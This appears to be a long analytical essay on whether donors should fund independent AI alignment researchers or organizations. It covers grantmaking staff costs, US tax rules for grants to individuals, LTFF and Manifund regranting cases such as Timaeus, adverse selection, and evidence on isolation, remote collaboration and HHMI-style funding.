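Funders have costs as well. Suppose one funder makes forty grants of $25,000 while another gives $1 million to an organization. If a year of one researcher's work costs $100,000, each grant buys three months, so the forty together buy ten person-years.

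Zhang and colleagues report that the LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications over 11 months, or 19.3%, and turned down 153 without a full review. At the same rates, a funder would need about 208 applications to make forty grants. It would reject 39 without a full review and 129 after one.

The LTFF didn't publish the time it spent on each application, so the hours below are assumptions, as is a cost of $100 per staff hour.

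| Step | Number | Assumed hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rejection | 39 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Rejection after full review | 129 | 3 | 387 |
| Review, contract, payment and follow-up for a funded grant | 40 | 8 | 320 |
| **Forty grants of $25,000** | | | **717** |
| Rejected organization | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Funded organization | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| **One grant of $1 million** | | | **180** |

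The forty grants cost about $72,000 to make, or 7.2% of the money, at $1,800 each. The single large grant cost $18,000, or 1.8%. Difficult cases may take longer than three hours. Before giving one researcher a $17,000 top-up for work on biotechnology risks, Zhang consulted an academic in the field and then checked the academic's reasoning with another outside expert. But even if every step took three times as long, the forty grants would cost about $215,000 to make, and each person-year would still cost less than half of Forethought's average.

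Most of the extra work comes from the grants being small. If the funder made ten one-year grants of $100,000, it would need about 52 applications and 179 hours of work, almost exactly as much time as the single grant to an organization. It would probably examine a $100,000 request more carefully, but even if that doubled the hours, the ten grants would take half as long as the forty small ones.

Applicants lose time too. If each of the 208 spends a working day on the application, as Wentworth did, that's 1,664 hours, or most of a full-time year. Applicants who get nothing do about four-fifths of this work. That's a lot of easily overlooked work for ten person-years of research, and longer grants would reduce it.

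Institutions also write many unsuccessful applications. For the first round of the Alignment Project, UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60. Roughly 700 applicants therefore didn't have to write a full proposal. Some grants to organizations involve much less competition. Resolution, for example, had a confirmed grant from Coefficient Giving six weeks after their first conversation.

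Staff time is a bigger problem for the largest donors than it looks from these percentages. To give away $1 billion in $25,000 grants, a funder would need about 717,000 hours of work, or 400 full-time staff. With $1 million grants it would need 100 staff, and fewer with larger grants. It could easily afford the extra salaries but might struggle to find 300 more people with good judgement about alignment research.

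A donor may not see any of these costs. The LTFF passed on every dollar that people gave to the fund, but it still had to raise money separately for its operations. Lightcone Commons normally charges openly for its operations, at 3% for its platform and 2% for its evaluators. On a $25,000 grant, the evaluators' share would be $500, enough for five hours at the rate assumed above. So a service with fees like these needs a fair number of larger grants, or evaluators who work quickly or cheaply.

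### American tax law and the cost of compliance

The strictest American rules apply to private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* explains that a foundation can owe a penalty tax on a grant to an individual for travel, study or similar purposes. Avoiding it takes more than advance approval, since the grant also has to be one of the following:

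- a scholarship or fellowship for study at an educational institution
- a prize or award
- a grant to achieve a specific objective, produce a report or similar product, or improve the recipient's skills.

A stipend for independent alignment research would most naturally fall into the last group.

The foundation applies for approval on Form 8940. It has to show that it selects people objectively and without discrimination, that its procedure is likely to result in grantees doing the work, and that it will collect reports on whether they did. Nobody on the selection committee may stand to benefit from the choice. The pool of possible recipients must also be reasonably broad, so this route is a poor fit for a foundation that already has one person in mind.

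The burden is largest at the beginning, because the IRS doesn't require a new approval for each program as long as the foundation's procedures stay materially the same. Making grants before approval is risky, since older IRS training material treats them as taxable even if they meet every other requirement. In a 1981 case, a foundation took 45 days of silence from the IRS as approval and made grants, but the IRS then rejected its procedure. The foundation could finish paying the fixed sums it had awarded without owing the tax, but renewals were taxable, which would have been a problem for any researcher relying on one.

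According to the IRS, a foundation can avoid the approval process by giving through another organization even if it has a good idea who will benefit, but it can't earmark the money for a named person.

Public charities, which generally raise money from a wider group of donors, don't need this advance approval. They should still record each grant's recipient, amount and charitable purpose, how they chose the recipient, and any family or business ties between the recipient and the charity's officers or major donors.

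Ordinary American donors can generally deduct gifts to qualifying organizations but not gifts to individuals. Giving through a charity doesn't make the gift deductible if the charity merely passes the money to someone the donor has picked, because the charity needs real control over how the money is used. This is one reason to use a fiscal sponsor, which takes legal responsibility for the project. Ashgro, for example, was the sponsor for the LTFF's grant to Miles. Sponsors commonly charge 5% to 10%, or $5,000 to $10,000 on a $100,000 grant.

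Paying a sponsor's fee can be cheaper than losing the deduction. Suppose a deduction saves a donor 30 cents on each dollar. If she gives $100,000 through a sponsor that charges 8%, the gift costs her $70,000 and the researcher receives $92,000. If she pays him directly with the same $70,000, he receives $70,000. The difference after his own taxes may be much smaller, because a true gift usually isn't taxable income for the recipient, while a research stipend usually is. For a few thousand dollars to a friend whose work the donor knows well, a direct gift is often simplest, and it requires almost no staff time.

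Compliance also affects which grants a funder is willing to consider. When the LTFF closed in 2026, it was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity legally responsible for its grants. The fund's chair wrote at the time that most grants had fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but that many of the most exciting ones were legally complex or risky for CEA's reputation. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. They involved disproportionate time and risk, and over time the chair began to avoid proposals that would be hard for CEA to handle.

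The chair gave no figures and listed several kinds of difficult grant together, so it's unclear how much of the trouble came from funding individuals. The chair also considered CEA's caution reasonable. CEA has kept grants to individuals within the scope of the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and is trying to make them easier to process, so it evidently thinks the difficulties are manageable. Still, if legal work discourages a fund from backing unusual people, donors lose some of the originality they hoped to get by funding individuals.

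### How much cheaper is the same researcher?

A fairer comparison holds the researcher and her pay constant. Suppose she gets $150,000 a year, including benefits, and needs little computing. At an organization whose other costs match Redwood's $73,000 per employee, she would cost about $223,000. Working independently, she might need another $20,000 for a desk, software and travel. An 8% sponsor's fee would add $13,600, and the funder's time on a one-year grant would add about $1,800. The total is roughly $185,000, or 17% less.

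If the organization also employs one manager for every five researchers, at the same pay, its cost rises to $253,000 and the saving to 27%. Several of these inputs are guesses, but reproducing the threefold difference in the headline figures would be hard without paying the independent researcher much less.

Lower overhead is still a reason to fund individuals, but a weaker one. For work that one researcher can do without much computing, a donor might save roughly a fifth or a quarter by paying her directly. But the organization in this example needs to make her only 20% to 36% more productive to justify its extra cost. Her colleagues could do that by talking her out of one bad three-month project a year.

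The argument for funding individuals is stronger for short trials. A donor can give a particular person three months to test an idea for $25,000. That is less than a tenth of the average yearly cost of one person at Forethought, and an organization is unlikely to hire someone because of a donation that size. But trials take the most staff time per dollar, so they suit donors who can judge an applicant quickly, perhaps because they already know her work.

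## How a funder decides which individuals to back

A short trial is an efficient way to find out whether someone can do research, but only if the funder doesn't spend weeks deciding whom to try. Donors disagree about how hard that decision is and whether it's harder than choosing an organization.

### Is a person easier to judge than an organization?

Some people who favor funding individuals think a good judge can tell how promising someone is in less than an hour. They find organizations harder to judge, because an organization has many people and projects, and its results in a field like alignment are difficult to measure. Their critics say a donor can easily list several organizations and choose one that's probably decent, but that picking exceptional individuals who share the donor's goals is difficult and error-prone.

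The two sides are partly talking about different donors. The critics have in mind someone who spends less than five hours a week on giving and donates less than $200,000 a year, and their opponents concede that most philanthropists shouldn't start with people. The two sides also have different tasks in mind, since an hour may be enough to judge a candidate but doesn't help a donor find one. Donors who already know unusual people have an advantage in finding candidates. One such donor gave unsolicited gifts of thousands of dollars to friends who were doing important work and short of money, and says that most of them later won large grants or contracts. However, the donor is the only source for these results.

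Organizations are easier to find than individuals. When Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers in 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied that he could immediately name five organizations able to absorb an extra $10 million. But judging organizations well takes more information. A Coefficient manager answered that a good group can look underfunded because news of its latest grant hasn't spread, or because it could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar. He also knew things about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees that made him pessimistic.

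Judging a very new organization is almost the same as judging the individuals in it. In 2021 the research group Rethink Priorities asked the LTFF to support a new team. Asya Bergal, who then chaired the fund, assessed each team member separately, as if they had applied as independent researchers. One of them was Linchuan Zhang, who later became an LTFF manager. Bergal hadn't read any of his research, so she relied on his forecasting record, his comments on a web forum and the opinions of researchers she knew.

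An established researcher can do some of the judging for the funder. The LTFF gave David Krueger up to $200,000 for his new lab at Cambridge without restricting how he spent it. The fund accepted that he might spend the money on a student it wouldn't have chosen, partly because he had a strong incentive to recruit well and the fund wasn't sure it could judge his applicants any better.

### How the LTFF chose John Wentworth

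The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report gives unusually detailed reasons for many of its 27 grants. One was $35,000 for Wentworth to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, his idea that very different minds will use many of the same concepts. The decision went roughly as follows:

1. **Application.** Wentworth described the research he wanted to do.
2. **Past writing.** Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), already knew his posts. His favorite argued that AI systems might learn human concepts well enough to be aligned more or less by default.
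3. **References.** Two other MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, thought highly of Wentworth's work and wanted it to continue.
4. **Scores.** Four of the six managers gave the maximum score. One gave a lower score, and one didn't score the application.
5. **Decision.** The fund made the grant, and Hubinger published the reasons.

Hubinger found the project exciting, but he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. He thought researchers with a record of good work should have "a sort of tenure" so they feel free to pursue ideas that others don't find promising. This is a clear case of funding a person rather than a project, and it fits Wentworth's own argument for independence.

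Wentworth was also easy to evaluate, because he had published a great deal and the people judging him had read it. The references may add less than they seem to, because Hubinger, Garrabrant and Demski all came from MIRI, which had a particular interest in this kind of theory. Hubinger considered MIRI researchers good judges of it, which is reasonable, but their shared outlook could lead all three to make the same mistake.

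Lesser-known applicants needed more checking. Bergal didn't know Toby Bonvoisin, who wanted $18,000 toward a doctorate on viral pandemics, so she called him to ask about his motives and plans. The fund asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI to look at the proposal for a $33,000 grant to an anonymous alignment researcher, and he thought it was "pretty solid".

Adam Gleave, another manager, set a fairly high bar for people who planned to work alone for a long time, because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. Adam Shimi met it and received $60,000 for a year. He had finished a PhD and wanted to join an organization eventually, and Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Because he was Shimi's mentor, Hubinger did not vote on the application.

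### What a funder can't see when nobody has hired the applicant

An employer can set a work test, speak to former managers and compare a new researcher with her colleagues for several months before offering a permanent job. If she stays employed, outsiders also have some evidence that her employer thinks she's worth her salary.

If nobody has hired the applicant, the funder lacks most of this information. It can read her published work, but it can't see how long the work took or how many projects she abandoned. It may also know little about how she reacts when someone shows her that she's wrong, which matters a lot if she'll be working without a manager.

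Substitute evidence can be hard to interpret. Shimi had published in good venues on distributed computing, but his papers had only six citations. Gleave didn't know the field well enough to tell whether this reflected poorly on the research, so he relied mostly on Shimi's newer writing about AI. Relying on public writing favors applicants who write well and already discuss alignment where grantmakers read.

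Someone with no record can still get a small grant. Marc-Everin Carauleanu was largely unknown to the managers when he asked for $2,491 to study how altruism evolved and what it might teach alignment researchers. Hubinger liked the question, spoke to him and knew the person Carauleanu would be working with. The small sum also lowered the bar slightly. Carauleanu now leads AE Studio's work on self-other overlap, so the grant looks like good judgment, but it's easy to find one such case among 27 grants five years later.

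### Why the remaining applicants may be worse than average

Adverse selection occurs when the applicants who reach a funder are worse than average because others have already hired or funded the better ones. This often made Gleave reluctant to pay for PhDs. Universities, governments and supervisors fund most good students, so the LTFF mainly hears from the people they turned down.

A donor should care how well earlier funders choose, because their choices affect how many good applicants are left. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 applicants are good, and that another funder supports 80% of the good ones and 10% of the rest. That funder backs 24 people and leaves 76, of whom only four are good. The next donor then starts with about a 5% chance of picking a good applicant instead of 20%. If the first funder is less accurate, and supports half of the good applicants and 15% of the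 rest, the chance is about 13%.

The effect is much weaker when applicants lack money for reasons unrelated to their ability. The LTFF gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a PhD because he wasn't a UK citizen and, after Brexit, was ineligible for most British funding. He had received five offers, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge.

Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, describes cases in which a funder had good reasons for saying no. (Linch is the name Linchuan Zhang uses online. He altered or combined some of the cases to protect the applicants.) They include:

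- an academic whose supposedly new line of research was common in his subfield, according to a scientist in a neighboring one
- a researcher who had produced nothing with an earlier grant, not even negative results, and hadn't explained why
- a project in a sensitive field whose leader had serious problems with professional competence, according to another grantmaker
- an applicant with a promising proposal but enough warning signs about integrity or character that Linch wouldn't recommend funding.

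Perhaps the most common case on his list was less dramatic: the LTFF had funded someone before and thought the results were mediocre.

Many of these projects later got money elsewhere. Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could act faster. In several of these cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

A donor often can't learn about these problems from public sources. Grantmakers keep some reasons for their decisions private because they involve confidential information, because publishing them might discourage good applicants, or because other funders might give too much weight to one person's opinion. It helps to ask applicants where else they've applied and then ask those funders directly. Austin Chen of Manifund thought such checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 but too slow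 for small ones. When he wrote this, Manifund had checked only two of its roughly 20 grants with other funders.

Rejection can also mean very little. Linch had doubts about one applicant, but another funder backed the applicant before he finished investigating, and he later became fairly sure that none of his worries had come true. The LTFF was short of money in the summer of 2023, so an applicant it didn't fund then might have been good.

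### Should funders back almost everyone who wants to try?

If good researchers are so hard to recognize in advance, perhaps funders should back nearly everyone. This is an extreme form of hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few large successes may make up for the rest. Chen compares it to investing in startups at the earliest stage, where an investor can afford 99 failures if the hundredth company grows a thousandfold. His own forecasting site, Manifold, looked "pretty sketchy" when it sought its first grants. The startup program Y Combinator turned it down, but Alexander's small grants program backed it.

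Wentworth disagrees with this approach, even though he benefited from early grants. The investor's strategy needs bets that succeed or fail for different reasons, but his *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) argues that newcomers tend to propose the same few ideas. He guesses that 75% of people who come from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI, and that most newcomers take about five years to reach something plausibly useful. He calls these impressions subjective and tentative. They mainly support training newcomers, and he thought a summer in the MATS mentoring program had saved the median participant about three years.

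One reply to Wentworth was that these are whole research topics, described too vaguely by a newcomer, rather than bad ideas. This reply looks better now than it did in 2022, because Resolution, which has one of the field's largest grants, plans to automate much of its alignment research. The idea may not work, but the plan shows that experienced people can disagree about whether a common first idea is bad.

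Funding weak research may also harm the field. In medicine, a useless drug eventually fails a clinical trial, but alignment has no equally reliable test. If funders pay for a lot of poor work, newcomers may learn from it, and outsiders who want an expert's opinion may ask the people who produced it. Machine learning has plenty of weak papers and still makes rapid progress, but researchers there can usually check whether a method works. The comparison therefore supports generous funding for experiments more than for abstract theory.

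Jeff Kaufman, another commenter on Linch's post, pointed out that startup investors can lose only the money they put in, while a grant can do harm. A grantee might spread dangerous information, for example, or argue for AI safety so aggressively that it puts people off. Chen thought how much this matters depends on how common and severe the harms are, and suggested comparing two sets of 100 projects. The table adds a screening process that rejects three-quarters of the harmful projects but also half of the best ones.

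| Projects | Fund all 100 | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| One worth +1,000, four worth −100, the rest about 0 | +600 | +400 |
| Two worth +1,000, three worth −1,000, the rest about 0 | −1,000 | +250 |

Chen believes alignment is more like the first row. Even in that row, the result depends on the cost of the grants, which the table leaves out. If each grant costs 5 units and screening also removes half of the projects worth nothing, funding everything leaves a gain of 100, while screening first leaves about 155. So funding almost everyone makes sense only if grants are very cheap or successes are very large, and if there is little harm.

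### Regranting

Regranting is a compromise between careful selection and funding everyone. A donor gives money to a program, which divides it among regrantors who each decide independently what to fund. Manifund credits the FTX Future Fund with pioneering the model. The donor no longer has to evaluate researchers, but someone still has to evaluate the regrantors.

Manifund (2025) looks for regrantors with good taste, enough free time and contacts that other funders lack. It announced ten regrantors that year, including Neel Nanda, each with a budget of at least $100,000. They typically make grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and the money can arrive within a week. Manifund's advice to them includes "Fund people, not projects", which it borrowed from investors who care more about founders than about their ideas.

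Regranting should reduce adverse selection, because a regrantor can offer money to someone who hasn't applied anywhere. It also draws on the regrantor's private knowledge. Hubinger, for example, had mentored Jesse Hoogland, one of Timaeus's founders, before helping to fund Timaeus in 2023. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, Richardson (2025) calls this the ideal use of regranting, since a donor may know that Hubinger is an expert but not which of his former students are good.

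The same closeness can create conflicts of interest. The LTFF kept Hubinger out of the vote on someone he mentored, while a regrantor can decide alone. Richardson was unenthusiastic about a $250,000 regrant that Dan Hendrycks made to a publishing project at his own organization, the Center for AI Safety. Richardson thought it was a reasonable use of money, but that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's projects could have given to them directly. Hendrycks objected to its inclusion among the weaker examples, partly because the project had just launched.

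Letting people decide alone also changes which projects get funded. Manifund had 13 regrantors in 2025. If each had an independent 5% chance of wanting to fund a particular project, the chance that at least one would is $1 - 0.95^{13}$, or about 49%. This helps strong proposals that most people misunderstand, but it helps harmful proposals that most people would recognize as harmful just as much.

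### Did one grant pay for the whole program?

In 2026 Manifund reviewed its regrants while raising money for another round, and put Timaeus first. Hoogland had posted the proposal through an open call, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023). Rachel Weinberg, one of the regrantors, offered to add 10% to whatever others gave, and Hubinger accepted. He became the main funder, and the four regrantors gave $143,200 in total. After Timaeus merged into Resolution and Resolution received a $160 million grant, Manifund claimed that its regrants had in effect grown 53-fold.

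Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) shows how it got this number. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Resolution's founding team came roughly half from Timaeus and half from the AI Security Institute, but Manifund conservatively credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million. The return is therefore

$$\frac{0.2 \times \$160\text{M}}{\$599{,}700} \approx 53$$

At that rate the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the regranting program had given out in total.

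The calculation treats donors as if they had bought shares. It compares the sums raised in 2023 and 2026 and assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each year, but it doesn't account for dilution. Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and each round would have reduced the earlier donors' shares. If each year's donors had bought a fraction $f$, the return would be $53 \times (1-f)^3$, or 27-fold if $f$ is 20%.

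Other assumptions matter too, such as whether to count the conditional part of Resolution's grant or only the $108 million base.

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53× | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | 133× | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27× | $3.8M |
| 20% of the $108M base only | 36× | $5.16M |
| Manifund's calculation with 20% dilution a year | 27× | $3.9M |

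So the claim that this grant alone paid for the program is false under several reasonable assumptions, though even the lowest return in the table would be excellent if the method were sound.

Counting a later grant as a benefit doesn't make much sense. Resolution will spend the $160 million, so for donors the money is a cost, and its value depends on the research it pays for. A big grant does show that Coefficient thought well of the team after seeing its work, which is some evidence of quality. But a company's investors can eventually check their opinion against its profits, whereas Coefficient may never find out whether it was right. The opinions of successive funders also aren't independent. Manifund says that public comments from Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, another of the four regrantors, probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

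It's also unclear what would have happened without the regrants. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and Hoogland's main claim was that the money let the team start months earlier. Starting earlier can be very valuable if powerful AI is close. But if that was the regrants' main effect, Manifund should get credit for a few months of research, plus a smaller amount for the chance that Timaeus would otherwise never have existed.

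The choice of example makes the result look even better. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive called the $160 million its biggest technical AI safety grant yet, so Manifund was measuring itself by the most extreme outcome available. Manifund chose its six top examples in retrospect, with help from Claude, which ranked all the regrants. Richardson's earlier review was more balanced and included three regrants, worth $550,000 in total, that he considered poor fits for the program. All three went to established organizations or their projects, so they don't show how often regrants to individuals fail. Manifund publishes a list of every regrant, which would let someone else do a fuller count.

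Timaeus was a team from the start. Its proposal on Manifund lists a core team of four, including a professor, and a six-month plan to test whether a new approach to interpretability was viable. It's a good example of funding a founding team early, but weak evidence that donors should pay individuals to work alone.

### Joseph Bloom and Rob Long

Two of the smaller grants in the review fit that claim more closely. In July 2023, Joseph Bloom had been doing independent research for six months when the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch gave him $25,000, enough for another six. Bloom released SAE Lens, a software library for working with sparse autoencoders, and partnered with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools for one of its open models. He now leads work on model transparency at the AI Security Institute.

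In October 2023 Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask AI companies to let him study their models. Joel Becker gave him $7,200, so that he could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare. (His subject is next to alignment, not part of it.)

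These cases show that later funding is a poor measure of how good a grant was. Eleos has raised at least 278 times as much as Becker gave Long, which would make that grant look several times better than the one to Timaeus, mostly because Long's grant was so small. Bloom's grant mainly produced tools that researchers widely use, and any money he raised later would barely reflect that. His case is arguably the best evidence of the three, because anyone can inspect what he made.

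They are still two successes chosen in hindsight. A funder could also already judge both men's abilities, since Long was an expert with good contacts at AI companies and Bloom had done six months of independent work. Abramovitch's other 2023 regrants on Manifund include $15,000 for a project combining brain-computer interfaces with a technique for steering models and $9,000 for forecasts about AI policy. The review doesn't mention either grant, though a fair account of his judgement would have to.

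### What a fair test would need

Grantmakers seldom find out how good their judgement is, because results take years to arrive and funders rarely follow the people they turned down. Linch (2022) says in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that in his first months he learned mostly from senior grantmakers and other advisers rather than from the results of his own grants.

A fair test would start with everyone who applied to a fund in a given year, including those it rejected. The fund would keep the scores its managers gave each applicant before the decision. After perhaps three years, experts who didn't know who got the money would assess what each applicant had produced, counting any harm as well as useful research.

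To tell whether its grants make a difference, a fund needs to track the applicants it rejected as well as those it funded. If 10% of grantees do something important, the fund might have chosen well, or 10% of all applicants might have done so anyway. The most informative comparison is between people who only just got a grant and people who only just missed one, since they should otherwise be similar. Better still, the fund could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, so that any later difference beyond chance would be due to the grants. Either comparison would measure the effect of the money. To measure the managers' ability to spot talent, the fund would have to check whether higher scores predicted better work among grantees alone, or among rejected applicants alone.

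Such a test is difficult because successes are rare. If 5% of borderline applicants with a grant produced an important result, compared with 2% of those without one, a study would need about 590 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the 201 projects that Manifund's regrantors have funded. A smaller study could work if the experts graded all the research instead of counting only the big successes, but it might miss the outcomes that hits-based funders care about most.

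A researcher might do well to start with the LTFF's old applications, because there are hundreds and the fund scored at least some of them. The researcher would need permission to see confidential material, and some rejected applicants might object to a stranger assessing their work from the last three years.

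## Isolation, feedback and accountability during a grant

A funder can choose a grantee well and still get a poor year of research, because someone working alone may have nobody who reads her drafts, questions her experiments or tells her to stop.

### What a researcher loses by working alone

Colleagues supply quick criticism. An employed researcher who misreads a graph may hear about it at lunch, while someone working alone may not find out until she posts the result months later. The Effective Altruism Forum post *frank feedback given to very junior researchers* gives examples of such criticism. One comment is that a classification scheme leaves out some cases, which matters more when an intelligent adversary is involved. Another is that an overview fails to mention the main company working on its topic, and that funders probably know the subject better than the author. Such comments take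 a minute to make and could save weeks if made while the project is still an outline.

Colleagues also pass on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching others and rarely write down. In alignment experiments, this might include a sense of which results are too good to be true, or how long to keep fixing a training run before giving up.

A manager can also end a project and move the researcher to another one without threatening her income. People get attached to ideas they've spent months on, and an independent researcher has another reason to continue, because a finished paper will look better in her next application than an abandoned one.

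Peer review is a slower form of feedback, but the reviewers are usually strangers with no reason to be lenient. Much of the field does without it, so it probably separates individuals from organizations less than one might expect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers built their own system outside academia, where people can train, find funding and self-publish as fast as new models come out. Employees who self-publish, however, have usually at least shown the draft to colleagues.

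A rough calculation suggests how much slow criticism might cost. Suppose that half of all projects have a fatal flaw from the start. A researcher working alone has a 10% chance of noticing it each month, while one with a regular critic has a 40% chance, and either of them then switches to a sound project. Over a 12-month grant, someone with a flawed project loses an average of

$$\frac{1 - 0.9^{12}}{0.1} \approx 7.2 \text{ months}$$

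if she works alone, and about 2.5 months if she has a critic. Averaged over flawed and sound projects, the critic increases her productive time from 8.4 months to 10.8, or by 28%. An organization with costs like Redwood's had to make a researcher 20% to 36% more productive to justify its extra expense, so on these invented numbers criticism alone could roughly do it.

An independent researcher can get regular criticism without an employer. Two hours a week with an experienced researcher, at $100 an hour, would cost about $10,000 a year. The difficulty is finding someone who understands the work and has the time.

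Critics also make mistakes. If this one talked her out of one in five sound projects after three months, the average loss would be about a third of a month. The bigger risk is that an abandoned project would have been the rare success that justified the funder's whole program. Critics are probably wrong most often about unfamiliar ideas, so they should help most with experiments that use established methods and least with attempts to reframe the problem.

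### Do most people do worse research alone?

In an online discussion about funding people, one commenter cited a common belief in alignment that most people do worse research independently than in an academic, nonprofit or company lab. The commenter asked why this wasn't strong evidence against funding individuals. Another replied that the belief didn't seem right, because most of the best work seemed to come from independent researchers and organizations of three or four people.

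The reply conceded that many independent researchers never get anywhere and that organizations get more reliable output from the people they hire. But its author thought much of that output did more harm than good. Jobs at AI companies seemed to have moved many people from alignment into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful without making them safer. People who got stuck on hard research problems tended to drift into machine learning engineering, and academics often ended up chasing prestige. One promising researcher the author knew of had joined a company and was writing a document to persuade colleagues about which research mattered. The author considered this better than capabilities work, but it wasn't the research that had looked promising.

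Both commenters were reporting impressions without counts, and their claims could both be true. Suppose 100 people work alone, and 60 produce little while five do excellent work. Among 100 similar people in organizations, suppose 25 produce little and two do excellent work. A typical person then does better in an organization, yet most of the excellent work comes from people working alone. Someone who thinks a few results will matter far more than the rest could accept the common belief and still fund individuals.

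The reply is weaker as a defense of working alone, because its only named examples are small organizations, where people already get daily criticism. Comparing independent researchers with those at organizations is also misleading if organizations hire the better applicants. A donor needs to know how the same person would do in each setting, and neither commenter could say.

The worry about capabilities work is mostly about what researchers work on rather than how well they do it. Good colleagues make a researcher better at whatever the organization wants from her, which may not be what the donor wants. *who aligns the alignment researchers*, another forum post, argues that any organization doing AI research has an incentive to do some capabilities work to pay for the rest, because far more money is available for capabilities than for safety. Its example is OpenAI, which took $10 billion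 from Microsoft. This pressure is much weaker for a nonprofit that is funded by donations and sells nothing.

### How much does distance from collaborators matter?

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022), the largest relevant study, examines the distance between teammates rather than how they are employed. It compared teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over two or more, using about 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. It counted a work as disruptive if it scored above zero on the citation measure that Wu, Wang and Evans used to study team size.

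| Chance that the work is disruptive | Same city | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, raw (remote means over 600 km apart) | 28% | 22% |
| Papers, with controls | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Patents, raw (remote means over 600 km apart) | 67% | 55% |
| Patents, with controls | 58.2% | 56.5% |

The controls include field, period, team size, career age, how closely connected the members were, and lasting differences between authors. With these controls, the gap for papers shrinks from six percentage points to less than one, so any effect of distance looks small.

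Lin and colleagues collected statements of each author's contribution to 89,575 papers in four journals, and found 21,373 scientists who had worked in both same-city and remote teams. These scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in same-city teams and 51% in remote ones, but their share of the experimental work hardly changed.

Junior researchers seem to lose the most from remote collaboration. In same-city teams, the chance that two authors conceived the research together was about 34%, regardless of the gap in their citation counts. In remote teams, it fell from 33% for equally cited authors to 23% when one had about 10,000 times as many citations as the other. A newcomer who only meets a famous mentor by video call might therefore end up carrying out the mentor's ideas, even if her grant was meant to let her develop her own.

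None of this applies directly to independent researchers. The study left out single-author papers, and it dropped any paper on which an author hadn't listed an affiliation, which reduced the sample from 58 million papers to 22 million. Teams may also work remotely because their project is easy to divide up, and the citation measure is disputed. Solo authors and small teams do well on that measure, so the study doesn't show that a lone researcher has worse ideas.

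The study by Lin and colleagues suggests that location may matter more than employer. It treats the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon as zero kilometers apart because they are in the same city. By that definition, an independent researcher in Berkeley who works with people from nearby labs is on a same-city team, while an employee of a fully remote nonprofit isn't.

### Feedback without early punishment

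A researcher gets feedback when someone tells her how her work is going. Accountability means someone can act on a judgement of the work, for example by stopping the project or refusing to pay for another year. She can have one without the other, since a friend can give frank feedback but can't cut off her stipend, and a funder can cut it off without explaining why.

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he had no strong results in time. The project worked within four years, and the reviewers of his renewal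 wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity*, then ask whether a different kind of funding would make such gambles more common. In Manso's earlier model of how to pay people to explore untested ideas, the best contract tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and provides prompt feedback. Without that feedback, people waste more time on bad ideas. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, funds university biologists on terms close to these. The table compares HHMI funding with NIH funding and a typical LTFF stipend.

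| | NIH grant | HHMI appointment | LTFF stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually 3 years | Usually 5 years, typically renewed at least once | Often 6 or 12 months |
| Paid for | A set project | A person | Either |
| First review | Like any other | Lenient | Like any other |
| If not renewed | Money stops | Two more years of funding while the lab winds down | Money stops |
| Feedback | Some, at renewal | Detailed, from leading scientists, plus annual meetings | Mostly what the grantee arranges |

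The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who mostly relied on NIH funding. Dropping people with no good match in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners. The researchers gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group before appointment, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

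The preferred estimate is that HHMI appointment increased the number of papers by 39%, papers in the top 5% by citations by 55%, and papers in the top 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier paper, and they moved further from their old topics. We would expect both more failures and more successes if people were taking bigger risks. That pattern is harder to explain if HHMI had simply picked rising stars.

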